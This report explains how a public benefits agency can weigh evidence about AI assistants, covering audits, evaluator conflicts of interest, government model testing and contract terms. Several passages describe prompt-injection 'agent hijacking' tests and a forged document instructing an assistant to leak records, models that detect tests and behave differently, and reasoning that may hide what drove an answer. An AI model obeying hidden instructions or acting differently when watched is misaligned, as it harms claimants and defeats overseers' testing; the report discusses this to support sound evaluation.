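The tracker has limits as a buyer's guide. Like a model card, it describes the model, not the assistant the agency would buy. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from judging the questions' quality. The company also sells security testing, so it benefits when people worry about AI security. Any bias would run towards finding problems, which is the safer direction for a buyer, but a developer near the bottom of a public ranking is also a potential customer. The tracker's list of changes includes a credit to Meta on the cheating test. Because Meta also makes models, a buyer can reasonably ask what it contributed.

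### The certificates officials already trust

Gray Swan's rankings are a few days old, and most officials have never heard of them. Officials are far more likely to ask a vendor for its SOC 2 report or ISO certificate.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's controls, chiefly those that protect customers' data. In the more demanding version, the auditor also checks that the controls worked over a period of months. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company's system for managing information security meets an international standard. An auditor might check whether the vendor closes the accounts of staff who leave, who can open the database of claimants' messages, and how the company responds to a break-in. These checks are useful, but neither process tests the assistant's answers to questions about benefits.

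Officials rely on these certificates partly because they are easy to use. A vendor either has one or doesn't, every vendor's certificate refers to the same standard, and officials don't have to interpret an accuracy figure. Certificates also directly address the concerns of the security officials who must authorise a system. The danger is that officials will treat a certificate as general evidence of quality. As the previous section described, many do so because they have found no equivalent for bias or accuracy.

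Brundage and colleagues describe conventional security auditing as mature, and some leading AI developers commission it. They consider checks for problems specific to AI far less developed, such as whether people can manipulate or steal a model. A vendor could therefore receive an excellent security report even if users could easily persuade its assistant to reveal someone's income.

A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is more relevant because it covers how a company manages AI. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for the firms that issue certificates under it. Once that is in place, the benefits agency could trust that a competent certifier had looked at Vendor A's processes for assessing and managing risks. Those processes ought to make a bad assistant less likely but, as with older certificates, the officer would learn little about the assistant itself.

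### Auditing the company as well as the model

Some of the claims that the officer finds hardest to judge are about the company itself, such as what happens when its safety committee objects to a release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check such claims by examining non-public information, as financial auditors do, and to publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

They warn that an auditor can be right about what it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer usually runs many models at once, including versions for particular customers, and the auditor may examine only the best-behaved one. Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may behave differently once it can use tools and work for hours.

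Their remedy is to attach a level of assurance to each audit, so that readers know how much to trust it. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can see | What could still escape them | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus a little internal information | Deliberate concealment; practice that differs from policy | $300,000–$600,000 |
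| 2, moderate | Months | Internal documents, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Long-running concealment; anything outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | All models and any process or decision | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

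They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote. Their sample level 1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This offers an official limited reassurance, because the finding covers only three weeks and one kind of harm, and auditors at this level largely rely on what the company tells them.

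AVERI, the organisation behind the proposal, has a stake in it. The nonprofit think tank wants outside audits to become universal, according to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*. Brundage led policy research at OpenAI, then left and helped to found AVERI. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Several of his co-authors work for evaluators that could expect more business if governments adopted the plan. These interests don't make the levels less useful. The paper also acknowledges the weaknesses of auditing in other industries, including its poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

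For the benefits agency, the plan has two gaps. Auditors would examine the developer's models and practices, so somebody else would have to test the assistant that Vendor A built on top. The agency also might not see the full findings. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders get a summary or a redacted version. Their list of who gets the complete report includes company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, but not governments that are only customers.

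### When the vendor pays the checker

Under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for authorising cloud services, independent private firms already verify the security claims of companies that want to sell to federal agencies. The companies pay these assessors, and Dudley (2026) calls this a conflict of interest in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, a ProPublica article. The small federal office that oversees the scheme was also an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. A conflict of interest does more damage when fewer officials can question the assessors' work.

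An assessor paid by the company it assesses can have reason to be lenient even without bribery. If it fails a client, it may lose next year's fee, and other clients may hear that it is strict. It may never hear about a client it wrongly passed, because the flaw may not surface for years. Over time, lenient firms will tend to win more work.

Approval from a lenient reviewer is weaker evidence that a safeguard is sound. In the earlier example, the reviewer approved 80% of sound safeguards and 40% of unsound ones, so its approval raised the contracting officer's confidence from one-half to two-thirds. Now suppose the vendor's money makes the reviewer more generous, so that it approves 95% of sound safeguards and 70% of unsound ones. Its approval raises her confidence only to about 58%, though the report in her file looks the same. A refusal from the generous reviewer would be stronger evidence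 than one from the stricter reviewer, lowering her confidence to about 14% rather than 25%.

The best-known example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor in that position could lose its consulting work as well as the audit if it upsets the client, and it may also be checking systems it helped design. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is different in several ways, and nothing suggests that Accenture has been lenient with anyone. But Accenture does help governments and businesses install AI. If the benefits agency hired it to set up an assistant that ran on Claude, Accenture would be evaluating Claude's developer while being paid by it, and would also be earning a fee from the agency for a project that depended on Claude being good.

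To guard against such conflicts, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has issued a standard called AEF-1. It bars evaluators from accepting pay that depends on their findings and requires them to publish a conflict-of-interest policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in AEF-1. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't address an evaluator's worry that it will lose access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. The worry applies even to a nonprofit that takes no fees, because it can't evaluate a model without access.

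Bak-Coleman's wider complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between all three. He asks how people would feel if oil companies, a charity funded by their investors and an environmental inspector were connected in the same way. The question is fair, and METR's own policy sets a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

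Bak-Coleman maps connections but does not show that any of them changed a finding. METR's public account of Anthropic's redactions is some evidence against such influence. The field is also so small that a rule against every past connection would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work. Contracting officers should ask who could cut off the tester's access as well as who paid, and give a favourable result less weight when the vendor both paid and controlled access.

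### Changing who pays and who chooses

If the problem is that the vendor pays the evaluator, someone else could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues list options including insurers, a regulator-run fund, large customers, and an industry levy. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence about how well each works, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk.

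Audits would cost little per employee if agencies shared the bill. For a single agency, a level 1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 would cost more than the $191,000 that an agency with 1,000 users would once have paid for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. But if four vendors each released five new models a year and the government paid $600,000 to audit each model, the total would be $12 million, or about $3.40 for each of the 3.5 million federal employees whom GSA says its AI deals cover. State and local governments could also share the cost. If each of the GovAI Coalition's 600 members contributed $1,000 a year, they could pay for one level 1 audit annually.

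A shared fund would also let buyers decide what the auditors look for and who gets the report. It would not give the auditors more access to the developer's models or documents. An evaluator paid by the government can test a public model as any customer can, but it needs the developer's consent to see internal documents or a version without safeguards. Developers have given that consent mostly to evaluators they chose.

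A public body could also assign evaluators at random, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones and evaluators wouldn't owe the work to the companies they assess. This would be easy with hundreds of competent evaluators, but with only a handful, most of them specialists, a random draw might send experts on deception to assess biological risks. If four organisations could do the biological work and two had to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, only two would be left in the draw, and the developer would soon know both well. Frequent rotation would also mean losing knowledge, because evaluators need time inside a company to learn how it works.

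A cheaper variation is to keep the evaluator and have a second one repeat a random tenth of its work. That would add roughly a tenth to the cost, and because the first evaluator wouldn't know which tenth, it would have a reason to be careful with all of it. For a similar purpose, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors.

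Accreditation would help an official who can't tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting whole firms. It decided that the market wasn't mature enough to certify methods or accredit firms, partly because experts are still working out the best methods, and a certificate might imply agreement that doesn't exist. It is also wary of setting up a regulated profession too soon. It plans to start with a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills that AI assurance requires. It plans to introduce formal certification later, perhaps beginning with auditors. An £11 million fund will support new testing methods.

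The consortium has begun work. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional standards, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement. techUK, which represents technology companies, leads the group that advises on behalf of industry.

The government's caution seems right, because the quality of what is on the market is uncertain. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. But the plan gives British contracting officers little help for now. They can't use a code of ethics to find out which firm can test a benefits assistant, and the government left certification of AI products out of the plan. Strict accreditation could also shrink the small supply of evaluators before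 improving it.

In the US, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon name some of its federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors of the government's frontier AI tests under Executive Order 14409. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for federal sponsors. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. They also have secure buildings, technical staff and existing contracts, which would keep the extra cost manageable. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions, as they do under FedRAMP.

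Of the proposed remedies, this one most directly addresses evaluators' financial dependence on vendors, and it draws on technical staff outside the few evaluators that test frontier models today. But the centres depend on funding from the agencies that want to use the models, and a laboratory might hesitate to fail a system that its sponsor was eager to deploy. The proposal also concerns classified tests of cyber capabilities, whose results a benefits agency would be unlikely to see. And the agency couldn't hire a centre directly, because of the same restrictions that keep the centres independent of developers.

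For its own assistant, the agency could take the simpler option of hiring a commercial tester to spend a few weeks trying to extract claimants' records and collecting wrong answers about deadlines, using only the access that any customer gets. The agency would write the brief, pay the bill and receive the whole report, and could share the cost with other agencies considering the same product. The tester couldn't assess the developer's safety committee or how the underlying model might help a poisoner, but it could give the contracting officer a failure rate for each vendor, measured the same way, before she signed.

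## Can governments test the models themselves?

The benefits agency might not need a commercial tester if another part of government had already tested the models. The US and UK governments both employ specialists who test models, and GSA runs its own tests on the models it offers to agencies. These tests help the contracting officer only if they cover something she needs to know about Vendor A or Vendor B and she can see the results.

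### Testers on the public payroll

The main US tester of frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

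The benefits agency can't assess those risks itself, so it could sensibly divide the work with the centre. The centre could test whether Vendor A's model would help a poisoner, and the agency could check what the assistant tells claimants about appeal deadlines. For this to work, the centre would have to tell the agency what it found.

The centre can test American models before release because their developers have agreed to it. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026), and it had renegotiated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. These five companies include all four winners of the Pentagon's 2025 awards. If Vendor A's assistant runs on a model from one of those four, the centre may well have tested that model.

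The centre has little money for this. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers even that too small for the centre's tasks. In January, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). By the previous section's estimates, basic audits of 20 new models a year would cost $12 million, more than the centre's $10 million allocation. By comparison, Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture.

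The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared political interference, including pressure to soften findings the technology industry would dislike. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

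A government tester is attractive to a contracting officer because it earns nothing from the sale. It is somewhat less attractive if it answers to officials who want agencies to adopt AI quickly, but still better placed than a firm the vendor pays.

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded. By the Associated Press's comparison, its budget is about $80 million a year.

### Following one test result

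In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The US centre's full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July, and NIST published the findings on 17 July in *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Findings published within a month or so of a model's release are soon enough to be useful in many purchases.

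The centre checked a vendor's claim, as a buyer would want. Z.ai had described the coding ability of its model, GLM-5.2, as roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private programming test that the centre wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

The centre also reported scores for several rivals, on its private test and on a well-known public one.

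| Model | Developer | Public test: fixing reported software bugs | Private test: rewriting programs in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 73.6% | 43.8% |

GPT-5.5 is six points behind Opus 4.8 on the public test and 17 points ahead on the private one. Both results can be right, because the tests involve different work. But an official who had seen the results of only one test would have chosen a different model depending on which test it was. The centre also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for these tests, to measure the most the models could do, so the versions on sale may refuse more often.

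The centre's test of "agent hijacking" is more relevant to claimants than either column, because the benefits assistant will open attachments that strangers send. The testers put each model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, hid an attacker's instructions in that material, and counted how often the model carried them out. They began with 31 publicly available attacks, none of which worked on GLM-5.2. Then they used software that invents new attacks and adapts them to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones.

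A vendor that had run only the published attacks could truthfully have reported a perfect score. The main lesson the contracting officer should take from this report is to ask whether anyone has attacked the assistant with methods designed for it.

Even if Vendor A had built its assistant on GLM-5.2, the centre's result would not describe the assistant. The testers ran the model on their own servers, and they warn that the same model may give different results on Z.ai's service or another company's, especially for security and safeguards. Vendor A's additions could also change the result. The adaptive attacks covered only one task and one entry point.

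She could also safely give less weight to the warning that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, whatever its test scores. This worries a national-security agency, but claimants would only have access to Vendor A's copy.

If both vendors use American models, which is more likely, she learns almost nothing from the centre's public assessments. The report includes scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for comparison, but Anthropic and OpenAI now sell newer models. Since September 2025, the centre has publicly assessed at least two other models, both from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. The centre has access to American models before their release, but she can't see its findings.

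The Associated Press contrasts this with car testing. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. A driver who knows nothing about engineering can use the results, because the agency tests the product the driver will buy.

Publication may have become rarer since the summer. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The GLM-5.2 assessment still came out five weeks later, but it remained the latest on NIST's page for the centre after the name change. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers,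 and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

### A classified benchmark

The order behind the pause was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It mainly concerns cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a five-step testing scheme.

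1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold on it. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several other offices, including NIST.
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold.
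3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access to the covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

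Every step depends on the developer's consent, because the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence or clearance for new models. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Even the 30 days the order seeks is longer than the few weeks, or sometimes days, that private evaluators usually get.

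Critics' main objection is that the NSA helps write the benchmark and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that no outside experts could catch a mistake. If the benchmark tested for the wrong kinds of attack, for example, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and nobody outside a few agencies could tell. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the same combination of a secret benchmark and a single decision-maker. The federation also notes that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners, and it wants NIST to publish some.

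There is a good case for classifying much of this. A realistic test of hacking ability includes working attacks, and publishing it would give them to criminals and reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. Developers could also train their models on published questions. Budd, who wants more publication, accepts that the NSA has world-class expertise in cybersecurity and that foreign adversaries may try to steal the technology. Companies would presumably be slower to hand over unreleased models without the confidentiality the order offers.

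These reasons justify hiding the questions more than the conclusions. The centre keeps its hijacking test private but publishes the results. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that in November, GAO investigators found that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did not stop them from developing detailed plans for attacks. So an auditor independent of the developers can test a safety claim on a very sensitive subject and publish the result. A government might still want to withhold some scores, since a published ranking of the best hacking models would also show thieves which one to steal.

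For the contracting officer, the label "covered frontier model" would mean that a model is good at cyberattacks, not that it is safe or unsafe for claimants. She might not learn of the designation, because the order lets officials share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention officials who buy AI. The order does tell the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for agencies, states, rural hospitals and community banks to get. A designation could therefore speed up a purchase, and a busy official could mistake it for a seal of approval. If a model had no designation, that would mean even less, because the model might be weak at hacking or its developer might never have asked for one.

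The administration has relied on voluntary arrangements elsewhere. In August, lawmakers criticised its AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while it worked with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In September, six AI companies signed the accord on superintelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

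### What a buyer can see on USAi

GSA works more closely with contracting officers than the NSA does. In 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where federal staff can try models from several companies side by side. Before offering a model there, GSA checks it for unsafe output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and has people try to break it, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. Agency administrators can see the results and compare models on cost, speed, ease of use and sensitivity to bias. An agency that likes a model then buys it through the usual catalogues.

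GSA has kept testing since the launch. Its officials told GAO that they run performance tests on leading models and track the results over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. They also run reliability tests before awarding multi-year USAi contracts. A nontechnical official could use these results, which come from a tester that the vendor doesn't pay.

GSA has a stake in the results, however, because it negotiates the government-wide discounts, publicises them, and runs the platform on which agencies try the products. If it found a popular model unsafe just after announcing a deal for it, the finding would embarrass the agency. GSA's position is somewhat like the NSA director's, though nothing suggests that it has softened a result.

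FedScoop reported that GSA has also created a process for approving "families" of models. This is a risky shortcut if one approval can cover a whole family. Google's Gemini models differed so widely in Gray Swan's cheating test that a good result for one would have been a poor guide to another.

The benefits agency could use USAi to run its own test. Its staff could take 300 of claimants' questions, remove the personal details, put the questions to the models behind Vendor A's and Vendor B's assistants, and have experienced caseworkers mark the answers. If the models scored 90% and 85%, the margin of error on the five-point gap would be roughly five points either way, so the difference might be luck. With 1,200 questions and the same scores, the margin would shrink to about two and a half points, and the agency could be fairly confident that one model was better. The agency would need staff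 time and somebody who can calculate the margin of error, but no machine-learning expertise.

That test would cover the models without the vendors' additions, such as a search of the agency's rulebook. The agency also couldn't use it to learn whether the assistant would reveal someone else's record, since the model on USAi has no records to reveal. GSA officials told GAO that high-impact uses need additional testing and continued monitoring.

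Two newer projects could help. In March 2026 the centre agreed to support GSA's evaluations on USAi, and the two plan to write guidelines for testing systems before deployment and build tools for measuring them afterwards (NIST, *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*, 2026). This is the closest formal link between the government's specialist testers and its buyers. It also helps the centre work around its small budget, since guidelines cost the same to write however many agencies use them. In July NIST launched a programme that grades models in select areas on data that only NIST holds (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). If one of those areas came to resemble answering questions about public rules, she could compare the two models on a test that neither vendor had seen or chosen.

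### Limits that bind the experts too

Some difficulties would remain even with more staff and more openness. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble working out how to test AI before and after awarding a contract.

Even specialists are still settling their methods. On 24 November the centre asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better somebody can do a task with a model than without it. To measure it, a tester has to know how well people manage with textbooks and a search engine, which is harder to establish than whether a model answers a question. In October Scale AI published DualChem, its first test from a partnership with the centre, which is meant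 to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

A sound test can still mislead if its users read too much into it. The centre sent 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. The centre then gave the model ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without saying that the purpose was criminal, and the model refused none of them. Vendor A's assistant could have the same weakness. It might turn down a caller who asks for a neighbour's bank details, yet include them in a summary when a forged document contains an instruction to finish processing the neighbour's file.

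Small choices in how a test is set up also change the scores. When the centre ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests without Z.ai's recommended instructions, the scores fell by 5–10%. The centre's scores on the public bug-fixing test tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores for the same models, probably because it gives the models different instructions, tools and limits on length. Officials therefore can't assume that a gap between the centre's score and a vendor's reflects a difference between the models.

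Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose Vendor B's model detects nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. Only about 100 of 1,000 clean tests would then show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test. By the 3/n rule, the highest plausible rate of dangerous answers in real use would be about 3%, not 0.3%. For an assistant that answers 200,000 questions a year, that means up to 6,000 dangerous answers instead of 600. Nobody can make this correction reliably, because nobody knows how often a given model detects a test.

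Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can read it for signs that the model suspects a test or is planning something it shouldn't. But this written reasoning may leave out some of what led to the answer, so a tester who finds nothing suspicious can't be sure that the model mistook the test for real use.

Training could not have equipped the contracting officer to solve these problems, since specialists haven't solved them either. But the problems do affect how much she should pay for reassurance. A certificate that Vendor B's assistant will behave well overnight is worth less if the model can tell when it is being tested, while a database that blocks the assistant's changes until a caseworker approves them works equally well either way.

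Government specialists are also unlikely to test the exact product she is buying, because one model may be used in hundreds of products. Only the agency, or someone it hires, is likely to test Vendor A's assistant with the benefits rulebook loaded and a dummy claims database attached. To run that test before signing and after each update, the agency needs Vendor A to supply a working copy and tell it when something changes.

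## What can a contract oblige a vendor to do?

Vendor A has little reason to hand over a working copy of its assistant, or to warn the agency about an update, unless the contract requires it. A contract can also spare the contracting officer some judgements she isn't equipped to make, by settling in advance what the vendor owes if its claims prove false.

Suppose she can't tell which vendor's assistant is more likely to reveal a claimant's record to the wrong person. She could ask both vendors to pay the agency $20,000 each time it happens. One leak a year would cost a vendor $20,000, and ten would cost $200,000. A vendor that expects ten might refuse the term, raise its price or improve its safeguards, and any of these would help her. She doesn't have to predict the leaks, because each vendor has to act on its own prediction. The term has some value even if neither vendor knows how often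 its assistant will leak, because the company that can do most to prevent leaks pays for them.

### What the White House tells agencies to ask for

OMB's April 2025 purchasing memo, M-25-22, relies mainly on work the buying agency does itself, such as assembling a mixed team and, before awarding a contract, testing systems on data the vendor hasn't seen. This work is hard for an office with few experts, and the memo lets each agency decide on many of the promises that would bind a vendor later.

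In December 2025 OMB issued a second memo, M-26-04, on what it calls "unbiased AI". It covers large language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants. The models agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory, and behave as neutral, nonpartisan tools. Vendors must document how they manage risks and give users a way to report answers that break these principles.

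Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that M-26-04 lets vendors assess themselves. OMB accepts vendors' own model cards and benchmark scores, and it sets no minimum level of detail. Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, notes that the earlier purchasing memo requires independent evaluation, while M-26-04 doesn't mention it. All of the more than 20 procurement professionals she interviewed wanted independent evaluation. In practice, M-26-04 would give contracting officers more of the documents they already struggle to interpret.

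Hickok also criticises the route that complaints take. A claimant would usually report a wrong deadline to Vendor A, which would then decide whether to act. The agency could easily fix this by requiring the vendor to forward every complaint.

Her most serious criticism in March was that agencies had to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", even though most of the big model developers already had contracts. That gap has since narrowed. Several of those deals were due to expire in September (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*), and the government can add terms to each replacement. But Google has extended its old deal into 2027, and xAI's 18-month contract, signed in September 2025, should last until about March 2027.

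### Three versions of one clause

OMB's memos give instructions to agencies. Terms bind a vendor only if they are in a contract, and GSA has written a standard clause for that purpose. It released the first draft in March 2026, after what the law firm Burr & Forman calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" (*GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026).

That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have allowed contractors to use only American AI systems. It would have given the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. If Vendor A had a policy against ranking claimants by how likely they were to commit fraud, its assistant would still have had to rank them, provided this was lawful.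 The draft also required vendors to report changes that weakened their safeguards, although it would have overridden some of those safeguards itself.

GSA eased its demands on vendors in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the second draft limited the licence to the work in each contract, replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US companies, and excused vendors from disclosing trade secrets. A vendor would pay to remove its system only if it failed to fix a fault after written notice.

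More than 75 comments followed, and GSA issued a final version at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it was a deviation, a policy that GSA can apply before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. It also applies to AI document and productivity tools, which GSA had partly exempted in June, if the model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. So it may cover the suggestions in the agency's word processor, which OMB's purchasing memo probably doesn't cover.

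The final version of the GSA clause drops the list of "unbiased AI principles," though vendors must still document on request how they test for them. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the removal with "Hallelujah," calling the requirement unworkable both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

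### What an official must know to use the terms

Under the final clause, the government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities it chooses. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the agency may test the version of the system that its own users have, and the vendor must make best efforts to supply the tools. This is an improvement over published tests of the underlying model.

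To use this right, the agency needs questions with agreed answers and software to send them, and it must decide in advance which result would be unacceptable. Caseworkers can write the questions, but deciding how many to ask is harder. Suppose an update makes the assistant give a dangerous answer once in 200 questions, up from once in 1,000. On a 300-question test, the updated version would still have about a 22% chance of giving no dangerous answers, and the old version would have about a 26% chance of giving at least one. With 3,000 questions, the agency would expect about three dangerous answers before the update and 15 after it, a difference that would be hard to miss.

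BSA, which represents software companies, asked GSA to use widely available tests instead of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". BSA has a point, because a vendor that fails a secret test can't tell whether the test was fair or what to fix. But GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 published attacks and failed against attacks designed for it, so a test that every vendor has seen would reveal much less. The agency could show the vendor a few of the questions it failed and keep the rest for later tests.

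The right to suspend use "at any time" is the term that requires the least technical knowledge. The June draft allowed suspension "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that there had to be such issues. Under the final wording, the officer doesn't appear to need proof of a fault, but she needs to know how the helpline would run without the assistant. If the agency has let half its telephone staff go, it can't use this right in practice.

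Officials can also abuse a power that needs so little justification. The tests may cover "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text left less room for political abuse than the earlier drafts but still gave officials some room to coerce vendors.

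The notice term gives a vendor seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers worse or less truthful. The vendor must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any harm it found. But the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the problem, as Zava points out, so the agency gets no advance warning. If Vendor A updates its assistant on 1 March, discovers on 20 March that the assistant is giving more wrong deadlines, and reports this on 27 March, it has met the term. At 200,000 questions a year, the assistant will have answered about 14,000 between the update and the report.

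The deadline also gives a vendor a reason not to look for problems. A company that runs no tests after an update won't find any problems it has to report, which is one of the ways of avoiding bad news that Ezell and Bucknall describe. The agency could close this gap by requiring the vendor to run an agreed set of tests after every update and send the results, good or bad. An official with no technical training can notice when results are missing.

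The vendor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. This standard is fair to vendors, since none can guarantee perfect answers, but it is nearly useless to the contracting officer. A wrong answer would not put Vendor A in breach. She would have to show that a competent company would have tried harder, and she doesn't know what competent companies do. An accuracy target in the order would help her more, for example 95% on the agency's own questions, with a tenth off the month's bill whenever the score falls below it. She could then check that the bill matches the score.

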